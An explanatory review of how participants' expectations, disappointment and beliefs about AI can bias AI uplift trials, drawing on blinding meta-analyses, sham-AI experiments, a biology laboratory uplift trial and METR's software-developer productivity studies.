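Extra dropout on this scale would by itself bias an uplift trial only slightly. If an additional 3% of the control group left, and 18.8% of them would have succeeded, counting them all as failures would lower the group's success rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The larger danger is that participants will stay but stop trying, which a count of dropouts can't detect.

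Patients who knew they were untreated also seem to have sought more help elsewhere. In the two trials that counted users of other treatments, such as painkillers, unblinded controls were 1.55 times as likely as blinded controls to use one, although the confidence interval (0.99 to 2.43) just includes no difference. Five other trials measured how much patients used such treatments and also found higher use among unblinded controls. If these treatments work, they would improve the control group's results and make the tested treatment look less effective. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot would have the same effect on an uplift trial.

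The same patients were therefore more likely both to leave and to look for substitutes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect these reactions to partly offset each other, with an unpredictable net effect. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the measured uplift is too large or too small just from knowing that control participants are unhappy.

### Expectations in education and cognitive training

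Education researchers long tried to deal with participants' reactions by giving the control group special treatment too. Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1989), in *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments*, found 86 studies that did this. Some gave control students extra attention from the researchers, and some told them they were in an experiment. The most common approach was to give control students an activity that took as much time or effort as the real program, or was just as new to them.

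Thirty-eight of the studies also had an untreated group and enough data for a comparison. The weighted average benefit of the real programs was 0.20 standard deviations (0.13 to 0.28). The special control groups did only 0.01 standard deviations better than the untreated groups (−0.07 to 0.08). Attention, novelty and knowing about the experiment evidently had little effect on these outcomes. The result is less informative about expectations, because the activities may not have led anyone to expect an improvement. Only four of the 86 studies cited evidence that the activity worked as a placebo.

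In 2013, Walter Boot and colleagues criticized psychologists for rarely matching expectations between groups. They focused mainly on research on cognitive training, in which people practice mental tasks or play video games to improve their memory, attention or intelligence. Trials often give the control group a different game, known as an active control, to match the two groups' time and activity, but participants may still expect more from one game than from the other. Boot and colleagues showed people short videos of an action game or a slower game and asked which mental tests each would help with. People expected the action game to help on the same kinds of vision and attention tests that had improved in earlier training trials. Those improvements could therefore have come from expectations, although the survey did not show that they had.

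The same problem would arise in an uplift trial if researchers gave the control group a better search engine or a course in reading scientific papers. The two groups might then spend equal time learning a tool, but participants would probably still expect more from the AI.

In 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tested whether expectations could change scores on intelligence tests. They recruited people for the same study with two posters, one promising brain training and cognitive enhancement and the other just advertising a study. Everyone then did the same hour of working memory training, which is practice at holding and updating information in mind. Those who had answered the poster promising cognitive enhancement improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not improve.

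An hour of practice probably didn't make anyone that much more intelligent. People who expected to improve may have tried harder on the second test. If so, a recruitment notice can change a score that participants can't simply fake, which would matter for uplift trials.

But people were not randomly assigned to the posters, so the suggestive one may have attracted those who were more motivated or more likely to believe that intelligence can change. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects in Working Memory Training*, a 2021 follow-up, examines whether that belief explains the result and, as its title indicates, concludes that it does not. The two groups could still have differed in other ways. In an uplift trial, everyone usually answers the same notice before random assignment, so a suggestive notice can't make the groups different at the start. It could still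 raise every applicant's hopes and leave the control group more disappointed.

Experiments that changed expectations in other ways have had mixed results. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes several. In one, college students scored higher on a knowledge test when they believed that the answers were being flashed on a screen too quickly to see, although no answers appeared. In another, telling people that a tone would improve or impair their thinking strongly changed how well they thought they had done, but not how well they actually did. In a third, telling people that a mental exercise was effective did not improve their performance.

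The contrast between perceived and actual performance resembles the one between patients' reports and observers' measurements. But expectations can also affect objective measures, as they did on the knowledge test and the intelligence tests. A student who believes that the answers are somewhere in her mind may keep searching her memory and recall something she already knew. Confidence in an AI might likewise help a participant use skills she already has.

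In some later training trials, researchers measured participants' expectations instead of assuming that an active control had equalized them. Baniqued, Allen and colleagues (2015) used an active control and measured expectations in *Working Memory, Reasoning, and Task Switching Training*, a trial of a game made up of six demanding tasks. Without such measurements, researchers can't tell whether a control activity was convincing.

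A convincing control activity can lead both groups to expect benefits. *Cognitive Flexibility Training* reports a trial with healthy older adults in which most participants, including many in the control group, must have thought they were getting the real training. The researchers had written in everyone's information booklet that they hoped to find benefits, and they suspect this led people to put extra effort into the final tests, whichever group they were in. Such shared expectations can make both groups improve without biasing the difference between them. An uplift trial can't easily produce shared expectations, because its control participants know they don't have the AI.

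## Experiments with sham AI

To study how believing in an AI's help affects people, researchers can tell them that an AI is helping when none is. Participants in these experiments usually expected to do better with the sham AI, and many thought afterward that they had. Their measured performance changed little or not at all. In a related experiment, however, people typed better on a keyboard that they believed came from research.

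An uplift trial can't separate people's reactions to having an AI from the help it gives them, but a sham AI can. In the notation introduced earlier, these experiments measure

Y(0, b₁) − Y(0, b₀)

where b₁ is now the reaction of someone who only believes she has an AI. Nobody has a working one, so apart from chance, any difference comes from what people believe.

### What the AI supposedly did

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled English words, with 45 seconds for each. They told some participants that an AI would judge their stress from their webcam picture and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. An animation suggested that the AI was analyzing the picture, but the difficulty never adapted to anyone.

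In one experiment, three groups solved the same 20 puzzles. One group supposedly had the webcam AI, another had an AI that responded to their mistakes, and the third knew they had neither. Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people and analyzed data from 255. They excluded most of the others for misunderstanding the instructions. For the other experiment, they recruited 100 people and analyzed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it.

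Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used a simpler task. A letter appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. They did this 200 times with an AI supposedly switched on and 200 times with it off. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly allowed the AI to adjust the pace to their stress. The researchers told 31 people that the system had improved earlier users' performance. They told another 33 that it was unreliable and had made performance worse and increased stress.

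Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used an ordinary office mouse as a sham AI device. They asked 28 students to click on targets with it in three rounds. In one round, the students knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed that an AI was correcting their movements, and in another, that the AI was using signals from a sensor under their left hand. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the AI seem real.

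### Expected and self-rated performance

People in the 75-person puzzle experiment expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the webcam AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 both times, so on average they predicted their performance with the AI accurately but underestimated how well they would do alone. A control participant in an uplift trial who underestimates herself like this might give up too early.

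After finishing, these participants still rated their performance higher with the AI than without it. In the three-group experiment, the AI that supposedly responded to mistakes raised both expectations and self-ratings, but the webcam AI had no clear effect on either.

Participants in the letter experiment also favored the AI when they estimated their own scores. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The negative description made no detectable difference to these estimates. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "we can't make them AI doomers simply by telling them a program doesn't work".

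An online follow-up suggests that this is partly because people don't take in the warning. Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and asked what they expected, without having them do the task. Before continuing, 46 of them had to answer questions about the description correctly. The other 44 expected to get about 20 more letters right out of 200 with the AI. The 46 expected only about 3 more, which was not distinguishable from zero, but still thought the AI would make them faster.

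Calling the mouse AI-assisted raised students' expectations from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Afterward, their ratings of workload and usability did not reliably differ between the rounds. Yet in interviews many described the AI-assisted mouse as smoother or faster, and one said it needed smaller hand movements. None of the students suspected that the AI assistance was fake. A researcher who relied on the interviews would have reported a benefit that the questionnaires and click data did not show.

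It is hard to know whether people who rate a sham AI highly believe it helped them or are telling the researchers what they want to hear. Kloft and colleagues argue that demand characteristics can't explain their results, because people who read the negative description were led to expect worse performance. But those participants may have assumed that researchers testing an AI would want it to work, whatever the description said.

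People can also report an expected experience without having had it. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2025) reports a thought experiment about an illusion in which a virtual body feels like one's own. The design hinted at the hypothesis, and participants gave answers that fit it without experiencing the illusion.

### Measured performance

| Experiment | People analyzed | Measure | With sham AI | Without |
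|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, separate groups | 255 | Puzzles solved | 67.6% (webcam), 71.1% (mistakes) | 70.6% |
| Kosch and colleagues, everyone tried both | 75 | Puzzles solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Letters correct | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Reaction time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 27 | Missed targets | 8.2% (movement), 9.0% (sensor) | 9.0% |

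The puzzle experiments provide fairly good evidence against a large benefit. Their published figures imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude gains above about 6 percentage points. A smaller gain is still possible, and would matter in an uplift trial where the AI's true effect was 10 points.

In the three-group experiment, participants without the AI knew that other groups supposedly had one. They solved as many puzzles as the others, so there is no sign that rivalry or discouragement changed their results. But the session lasted only about 15 minutes, and they had little reason to mind not having an AI that just adjusted puzzle difficulty.

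Kosch and colleagues also found that the more people expected the AI to help, the better they did with it compared with working alone (a correlation of 0.28 in the 75-person experiment). They treat this as partial support for an effect on performance. But they didn't assign these expectations at random, and they asked about them before each round. Someone who had already finished one round might expect more from the next because she could tell she was improving with practice, in which case her expectation would predict her improvement without causing it.

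Kloft and colleagues report that participants were 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate when they thought the AI was on. Both differences passed the paper's statistical threshold, although they describe performance in the abstract as only "descriptively" better. For comparison, practice made participants 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

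The evidence for the gain in speed is weaker than it looks. The main statistical model allowed people to differ in their overall speed but not in how much the sham affected them, which can make an average effect seem more certain than it is. The average gain was 0.12 times the standard deviation of people's individual gains. With 58 people, an ordinary paired t-test would give t ≈ 0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9, below the value of about 2 needed for statistical significance.

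There is also little sign that believing in the AI caused the gain. After Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI and 27 said they had doubted it somewhat. The difference in reaction time did not depend on their answers. That is surprising if belief was the cause, though people may not report their earlier beliefs accurately once they know the truth.

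In the experiment that did find better performance, Iarygina and colleagues led people to believe they were evaluating a keyboard based on research. Those people typed better and gave the keyboard higher ratings. People already know how to type but may not normally type as well as they can, so extra effort can improve their typing immediately. In this respect, typing is more like the Tanzanian doctors' work than a beginner's attempt to culture cells.

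Iarygina and colleagues attribute the improvement to demand characteristics. Participants may have wanted the researchers' keyboard to succeed, but they may also have typed more confidently because they thought it was better. An uplift trial has the same ambiguity, since a participant who believes the AI works can easily guess that the researchers expect it to.

### Taking risks and writing prompts

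A belief about AI could change how people approach a task even if it doesn't immediately change their score. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a belief makes people take more risks. They analyzed results from 27 people who wore a cap of electrodes. The researchers told participants that an AI was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds that would improve their visual processing, but there were no sounds.

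The participants saw 27 cards face up for a second, and the cards then moved too quickly to follow. They turned over as many as they dared. Most cards gained them points, but either one or three cards lost them many more points. They expected to score 480 points with the device on and 347 with it off, and they still thought it had helped after playing.

People turned over about 0.8 more cards per round when they believed the device was on, but the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.0, so there may have been no effect. Villa and colleagues say any difference was smaller than one card and negligible. However, their model codes the two conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference is twice the coefficient they report. An increase of two cards, the top of the interval, would be about a tenth of the number people usually turned over.

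The researchers did find that people who expected the device to help them most took more risks with it on. As in the puzzle experiments, they did not assign those expectations at random, so people who expected a large benefit may have differed in other ways. In *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a press statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Welsch says that people are more inclined to take risks when they believe technology has enhanced them. That claim is stronger than the direct comparison supports.

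For uplift trials, it would be more useful to know whether people's beliefs about a chatbot change how they use it. Klesel and Messer (2026) studied this in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*. They let 365 people in the UK choose between two models, one labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Klesel and Messer compared users' experiences among 173 people who had also seen energy ratings, which favored the three-star model. The 68 who chose that model were less satisfied with their model, and rated its quality lower, than the 105 who chose the other one. The two groups wrote similar numbers of prompts (medians of 4.5 and 4), of similar length. But the researchers' calculations indicate that the study had little chance of detecting differences in prompting as small as those observed.

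The experiment also can't show that the stars caused the lower ratings, because people chose their own model, and those who chose the energy-efficient one may already have thought less of AI. Random assignment to the labels would solve that problem. The experiment did not measure task performance either, so even identical prompting would not show whether people trusted the answers equally or used them equally well.

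### A sham detector in a colonoscopy trial

Another design gives one group a working AI and the other a sham that looks the same. Researchers who regard expectations as a confound want this comparison because both groups then expect the same thing.

A trial that uses a sham AI as its control does not measure the effect of participants' beliefs about the AI, because no group knows it has no AI. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that used a sham control.

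A well-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (2020), Pu Wang and colleagues tested software that detects polyps in the video. They randomly assigned patients to an examination with the real software or a sham version. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew which was in use.

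The software's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer told the doctor about each alert. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 34% of the 484 patients examined with the real software, compared with 28% of the 478 examined with the sham. Since the doctors did not know which version they had, greater effort with the real software can't easily explain the difference.

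The sham was possible because the software's output is simple. An alert only points to a place in the picture, and the doctor then looks and decides whether a polyp is there. Real detectors raise false alarms, so a sham can raise them without seeming broken. If the sham misses a polyp that the doctor also misses, nobody in the room finds out. The doctor can also do the examination without the software, so a useless detector does not stop the work.

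A sham chatbot is harder to disguise than a sham detector, whose brief alerts hide its quality. Participants would choose their own questions and could test the chatbot with one whose answer they already knew. An observer could read the replies aloud, but researchers still can't hide the quality of the text, because the text itself is the help participants asked for.

A sham chatbot could give fluent but wrong instructions, and a beginner might not notice the errors at first. But they could make her perform worse than she would with no AI, and the comparison would then exaggerate the benefit of the real system. Even the colonoscopy sham may have slightly worsened doctors' performance if its alerts distracted them. A weaker working model would be more convincing, but the trial would then measure the difference between two models rather than the effect of having AI.

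Blinding can also change how people use a working system. A doctor who knows the software may be a sham has reason to trust its alerts less than a doctor who knows it is real. The trial could then show less over-reliance, or less benefit, than would occur in ordinary use.

### Belief in a sham and belief in a working AI

Most of the shams supposedly worked in the background, which made them easier to believe in than a sham chatbot would be. Participants did not ask them for anything, so they had little chance to see them fail. The sessions were also short, about 17 minutes for the letter task and 40 for the longer puzzle experiment, so they can't show whether the effect of such a belief would fade or grow over eight weeks.

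The tasks also required no new knowledge. People unscrambled familiar words, recognized letters and clicked on targets, which depended mainly on attention and existing skill. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether confidence helps a beginner learn a laboratory procedure. With only 27 or 28 people, the card and mouse experiments could also have missed effects large enough to matter in an uplift trial.

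Even a large, precise experiment with a sham AI would not measure how much belief adds to success when the AI is capable. A second attempt, like the extra effort that comes from being observed, raises the chance of success more with a working AI. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it, a belief that leads someone to try twice instead of once adds about 2 percentage points with a sham and 21 with a working AI.

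The puzzle, letter and mouse experiments also can't measure the harm from over-reliance, because their imaginary assistants gave no instructions that anyone could wrongly follow.

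## What AI uplift trials have recorded about participants' reactions

Published uplift trials contain few direct signs of rivalry, discouragement or demand effects. In the Active Site trial, control participants attended about as regularly as the AI group and reported about as much effort. The clearest reaction was in a trial of software developers, many of whom kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the researchers collected it for other purposes.

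### Effort and attendance in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues found no benefit of AI on their main outcome. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (P = 0.059).

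The assessors and analysts were blinded, so they could not have favored either group. Everyone took the same AI course before the draw and was offered the same hourly pay and completion bonus, so differences in training or pay can't explain the result. Participants' reactions to their assignment remain a possible explanation.

Rivalry among the controls can't explain why the AI group did so badly, because how hard the controls worked could change only their own success rate. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Even if every control participant had failed, the measured uplift would have been 5.2 percentage points, far below the planned 21.6. Discouragement among the controls can't explain the null result either, because it would have made the AI look more helpful. If participants' reactions hid a large benefit, those reactions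 must have been mainly in the AI group.

The results for individual tasks are more sensitive to what the controls did. If five more controls had succeeded at growing cells, the AI group's lead in that task would have shrunk from 13.6 percentage points to 7, so discouragement among the controls could account for part of the apparent benefit.

#### What the workload ratings show

Participants rated their workload every day on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The table shows the average ratings in the first and last weeks.

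| Rating | Control, week 1 | Control, week 8 | AI, week 1 | AI, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Performance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The controls did not report much less effort or much more frustration than the AI group, as would have been expected if going without AI had badly discouraged them. Frustration fell in both groups, and effort fell slightly more in the AI group. By the eighth week the controls reported 0.3 points more effort than the AI group, which is consistent with rivalry. But individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way.

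Hong and colleagues describe the performance ratings as similar too, but the two groups' ratings differed by about half a standard deviation in the first week. It is unclear which group rated its performance as better, because the standard questionnaire gives worse performance a higher number and some researchers reverse the scale. If a higher number meant better performance here, the AI group may have been right that it was doing better. Its members typically passed the first task, which tested how accurately they measured liquids, after two days, while the controls took three.

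The ratings could also miss the people who reacted most. Participants rated only the tasks they said they had worked on, so someone who had given up on a task stopped rating it. The questions were about the work itself, and a participant in the control group could resent not having the AI without finding the day's work more frustrating. Nobody rated their workload before being assigned to a group, so the ratings can't show whether both groups worked harder than usual because they were in a study.

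#### What attendance shows

Hong and colleagues separately analyzed the 128 participants, 64 in each group, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That leaves 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (16.9%) and 12 of the 76 controls (15.8%) who attended fewer.

This rules out large-scale dropout by disappointed controls, but not a small amount. With groups of this size, the true rate of falling short could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points higher among controls than in the AI group to about 13 points lower. In the medical trials that randomized blinding, dropout was about 3 percentage points higher among controls who knew they were untreated. The Active Site trial was too small to detect a difference of that size.

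Although similar numbers of people withdrew from each group, some controls may have left because they were disappointed, and people in the AI group may have left for other reasons. Two members of the AI group withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the AI.

Attendance figures also can't show whether people who stayed had stopped trying. Among the regular attenders, the AI group's lead in growing cells was slightly larger than in the whole trial (79.7% against 62.5%). Irregular attendance therefore does not explain that lead, but discouragement among controls who kept attending still could.

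#### What participants did in the laboratory

The number of attempts comes closer to measuring effort. Controls needed a median of eight attempts to pass the liquid-measuring task and four to grow cells, compared with five and three in the AI group. Many controls evidently kept trying after repeated failures. But people with less help may need more attempts, so this is not evidence of rivalry.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22, and its members were more likely to start the tasks. Starting a task takes little skill, so this difference may have arisen because the AI made unfamiliar work less daunting or because some controls became discouraged before they began.

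In the survey at the end of the trial, two control participants said they had broken the rules by using an AI tool once, and two said they had used one occasionally. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported use did not change any of the trial's conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

### Changing beliefs about AI

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those in the AI group became less convinced that it had. However, Hong and colleagues describe the measure in the main text as beliefs about how much AI helped, but in the chart's caption as participants' confidence that they would succeed. Participants also knew their group before they first answered, so their first answers may already reflect a reaction to their assignment.

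Hong and colleagues think the AI users became less convinced because they had discovered the AI's limitations. They argue that general difficulty with the tasks can't explain the change, since the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. This is plausible, but the controls had no AI to judge, so their change needs a separate explanation. They may have wanted something to blame after eight weeks of failed procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models during the trial, and news of them may have raised the controls' expectations.

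A growing belief that AI would have helped could lead to resentful demoralization, or it could equally lead participants to search harder for good instructions. The effort ratings show no sign of a large change in either direction.

The AI group's loss of confidence in AI is some evidence against a strong demand effect on the questionnaire. Participants who thought the researchers wanted AI to look useful, and who wanted to please them, would presumably have kept saying that it helped. But in a trial about bioweapons, participants might think the researchers were hoping to find that AI doesn't help much, and might rate it as less helpful to please them.

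Both the researchers and outside experts expected a benefit. In a companion survey, forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the controls would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recalls that the result surprised most of them. Expecting a large benefit was evidently not enough to produce one. The same researcher cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside a study.

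### Wrong advice as an explanation for the null result

The AI may have failed to help because its advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the Active Site data by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The team checked participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks.

The reanalysis focuses on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. They could do this at a computer, so a language model should have been especially useful. In the AI group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. This made it look as though most people knew what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

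However, many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked:

12 / 56 = 21% success if 56 people had the right materials

12 / 29 = 41% success among those whose whole approach could have worked

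Practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. But the 29 may have been more capable than the others, in which case better advice would not have raised everyone's chance of success to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the laboratory work anyway.

The team also found that models from mid-2025 made serious mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make. The older models did much worse with poorly written prompts. A new trial could therefore find a larger uplift even if its participants reacted the same way.

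Comparing the tasks also suggests that wrong advice is a better main explanation than rivalry or low morale. In this task, about 16% of the AI group succeeded, compared with about 18% of the controls. In the cell-growing task, where the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, the AI group was ahead. Rivalry and low morale would probably have affected both tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because chance could explain the difference between the tasks.

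#### Wrong advice and over-reliance

The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found may also be cases of over-reliance, since wrong advice does no damage unless someone follows it. A participant's conversations and notebooks can show that she followed a bad recommendation, but not whether she would have checked it more carefully at home, so they can't show whether her trust in the AI biased the trial.

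The amount of AI use gives little sign of over-reliance. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Heavier users were not clearly better or worse at growing cells (estimated odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

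Some participants may have used the AI too little. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a picture of their cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The same participant can follow bad advice on one task and neglect useful help on another.

### Developers' beliefs in METR's 2025 trial

Researchers can compare beliefs with results more directly when the same people work both with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison from a METR trial of 16 software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on large, established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

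Before each draw, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed AI had saved them time, estimating an average reduction of 20%.

Like many people who used a sham AI, the developers thought that AI had improved their performance when the measurements showed no improvement. But the developers had used a real AI for many hours. They may have judged their speed by how easy the work felt, or remembered the times when AI helped. Some may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although their answers matched what they had predicted at the start.

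#### Why a wish to help the researchers can't explain the slowdown

The developers could easily have guessed that METR was looking for a speedup. The recruitment material said that METR wanted to know when AI might greatly accelerate AI research, and suggested that participants might like to find out whether AI "actually speeds you up".

A developer who wanted to confirm the hypothesis that AI speeds up work would have worked faster with AI and slower without it. Developers were instead slower with AI, so this motive can't have caused the slowdown, but it may have made the slowdown look smaller than it was.

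Developers reported their own working times, so their beliefs could have influenced the result. Becker and colleagues checked the reports against screen recordings. On tasks with both kinds of data, work took 25% longer with AI according to the recordings and 24% longer according to the reports. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though it could be calculated correctly from the times they reported.

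#### Effort with and without AI

Some reactions could have exaggerated the slowdown. Experienced developers might have tried harder without AI to show that they didn't need it. They could compete with the AI even though there was no other group to compete with, since everyone worked under both conditions.

There is little evidence of this. In interviews after the trial, the researchers asked developers about their effort and concentration, and about how screen recording had affected them. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. The recordings show a somewhat larger share of idle time when AI was allowed. Some of that difference may be a real effect of AI, since developers have to wait while it writes code, and one used those waits to go on Twitter.

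METR paid the developers $150 an hour and offered no bonus for speed. Becker and colleagues thought a bonus might encourage people to divide their work into smaller tasks or lower its quality. Developers therefore lost no pay by taking longer, with or without AI. They also chose the order of their tasks after random assignment. They might have done the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, although none reported doing so.

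Few developers seem to have used AI on tasks where it was not allowed. The researchers found three cases in 54 recordings of such tasks, and at least one looked accidental. They removed another developer from the study for widespread cheating.

### Overuse of AI because of the experiment

Several developers said that taking part in the trial sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. This is unusually direct evidence that a trial can change how people use AI, though it doesn't show how much such use contributed to the slowdown.

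On tasks where AI was allowed, METR's instructions let developers use it as much or as little as they found helpful, or not at all. But the researchers gave the developers Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and trained them to use it. The researchers also watched recordings and sometimes emailed tips on using it more effectively. A developer could reasonably have concluded that METR wanted to see the tool in use.

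After the trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. They then compared the slowdown across these groups, but reported the result inconsistently. In the discussion of overuse they report no clear effect, and in a summary table they describe the slowdown as similar for overuse and normal use. In the chart's caption, however, they report a greater slowdown among developers who had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible.

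Both descriptions could fit the same chart if the estimated slowdown was larger among developers who reported overuse but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real difference. The more cautious description is safer because the trial had only 16 developers, split among the answers, and Becker and colleagues warn that it was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. They classify overuse as a factor with an unclear effect.

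Even a clear difference would not show that overuse caused the slowdown. The developers chose how much AI to use and described their use only after the trial. Someone who had lost hours to bad AI suggestions might be more likely to remember using AI too much.

Developers might also overuse AI because they think it makes them faster. Becker and colleagues list this overoptimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. It would affect developers outside a trial too, unlike pressure from an experiment, so the time they lose to it is part of the ordinary effect of having AI.

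### Missing tasks and developers in METR's later trial

In August 2025, METR began a new trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 others. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half of their work. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

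The estimated time savings were 18% among the original developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% increase in time) and 4% among the new ones (from a 15% saving to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each without AI and 9 hours with it. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI would reduce the total time from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the expected saving in the trial falls to 10%, even though the trial hasn't changed how fast anyone works.

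Withholding tasks creates a selection effect, in which the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those the researchers want to learn about. METR's reports of withheld tasks don't suggest a demand effect, because they don't mention any beliefs about what the researchers expected. One developer did say they wanted to help METR update its data, but they were torn because they also liked using AI.

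#### Before and after the draw

How a missing task affects the trial's estimate depends on whether it went missing before or after random assignment. If developers withhold a task beforehand, the remaining tasks are still divided fairly, so the trial gives a fair estimate for those tasks but not for the developers' work as a whole.

If developers abandon a task after learning that they can't use AI, this may bias the comparison. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short, and the measured time saving is too small. Abandoning quick tasks would have the opposite effect.

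Giving up on tasks because AI is not allowed also resembles resentful demoralization, which need not involve any belief about METR's hypothesis.

The earlier trial had no similar imbalance. Three developers left a total of seven tasks unfinished that they had been assigned to do without AI, and four left a total of six unfinished where AI was allowed. Among the remaining developers, AI still increased working time by 21%. The trials probably differed because developers had become more attached to AI by late 2025. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tasks they disliked.

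These developers had relied on AI in their ordinary work and had to give it up for some tasks. Participants in a misuse trial who already use chatbots every day may feel the same way, because being in the control group would take away a familiar tool rather than deny them a new one.

METR's later trial also had a measurement problem that better motivation would not solve. Some developers worked on something else while AI agents completed a task, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed, so work completed faster was not always equivalent.

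### Instructions and incentives in other trials

METR told the developers in its trial to use AI only as much as they found helpful, but some other researchers have encouraged participants to use it. Those trials compare people encouraged to use AI with people who lack it, rather than simply comparing people with and without access.

#### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. The researchers encouraged the ChatGPT group to use its "deep research" mode, which searches for sources and writes a detailed report. Some participants complained that the long answers slowed them down, so the encouragement may have increased the use of AI but reduced its benefit.

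Each group had five people. Three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it. One person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so these results can't show whether participants reacted to their assignment.

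Staff could also have influenced the results. Experts offered help to anyone who was stuck, for example by helping to write another prompt. They tried not to give away the next step, but they would have known who had AI, and giving one group more help would have biased the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that, because of this help, the controls' success is not a reliable indication of what they could do alone.

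The researchers recommend that observers record what participants do and avoid guessing what they think or feel. This is sensible advice for an observer who sees a participant put down her pipette and sigh. Researchers can still ask participants what they expect, but the published account of the pilot describes no such question.

#### The computer-based study of novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people answered about 17% of questions correctly with AI and about 5% without it. The researchers encouraged people to use AI whenever they had it. They warn that participants' expectations may have biased the results because there was no placebo for AI.

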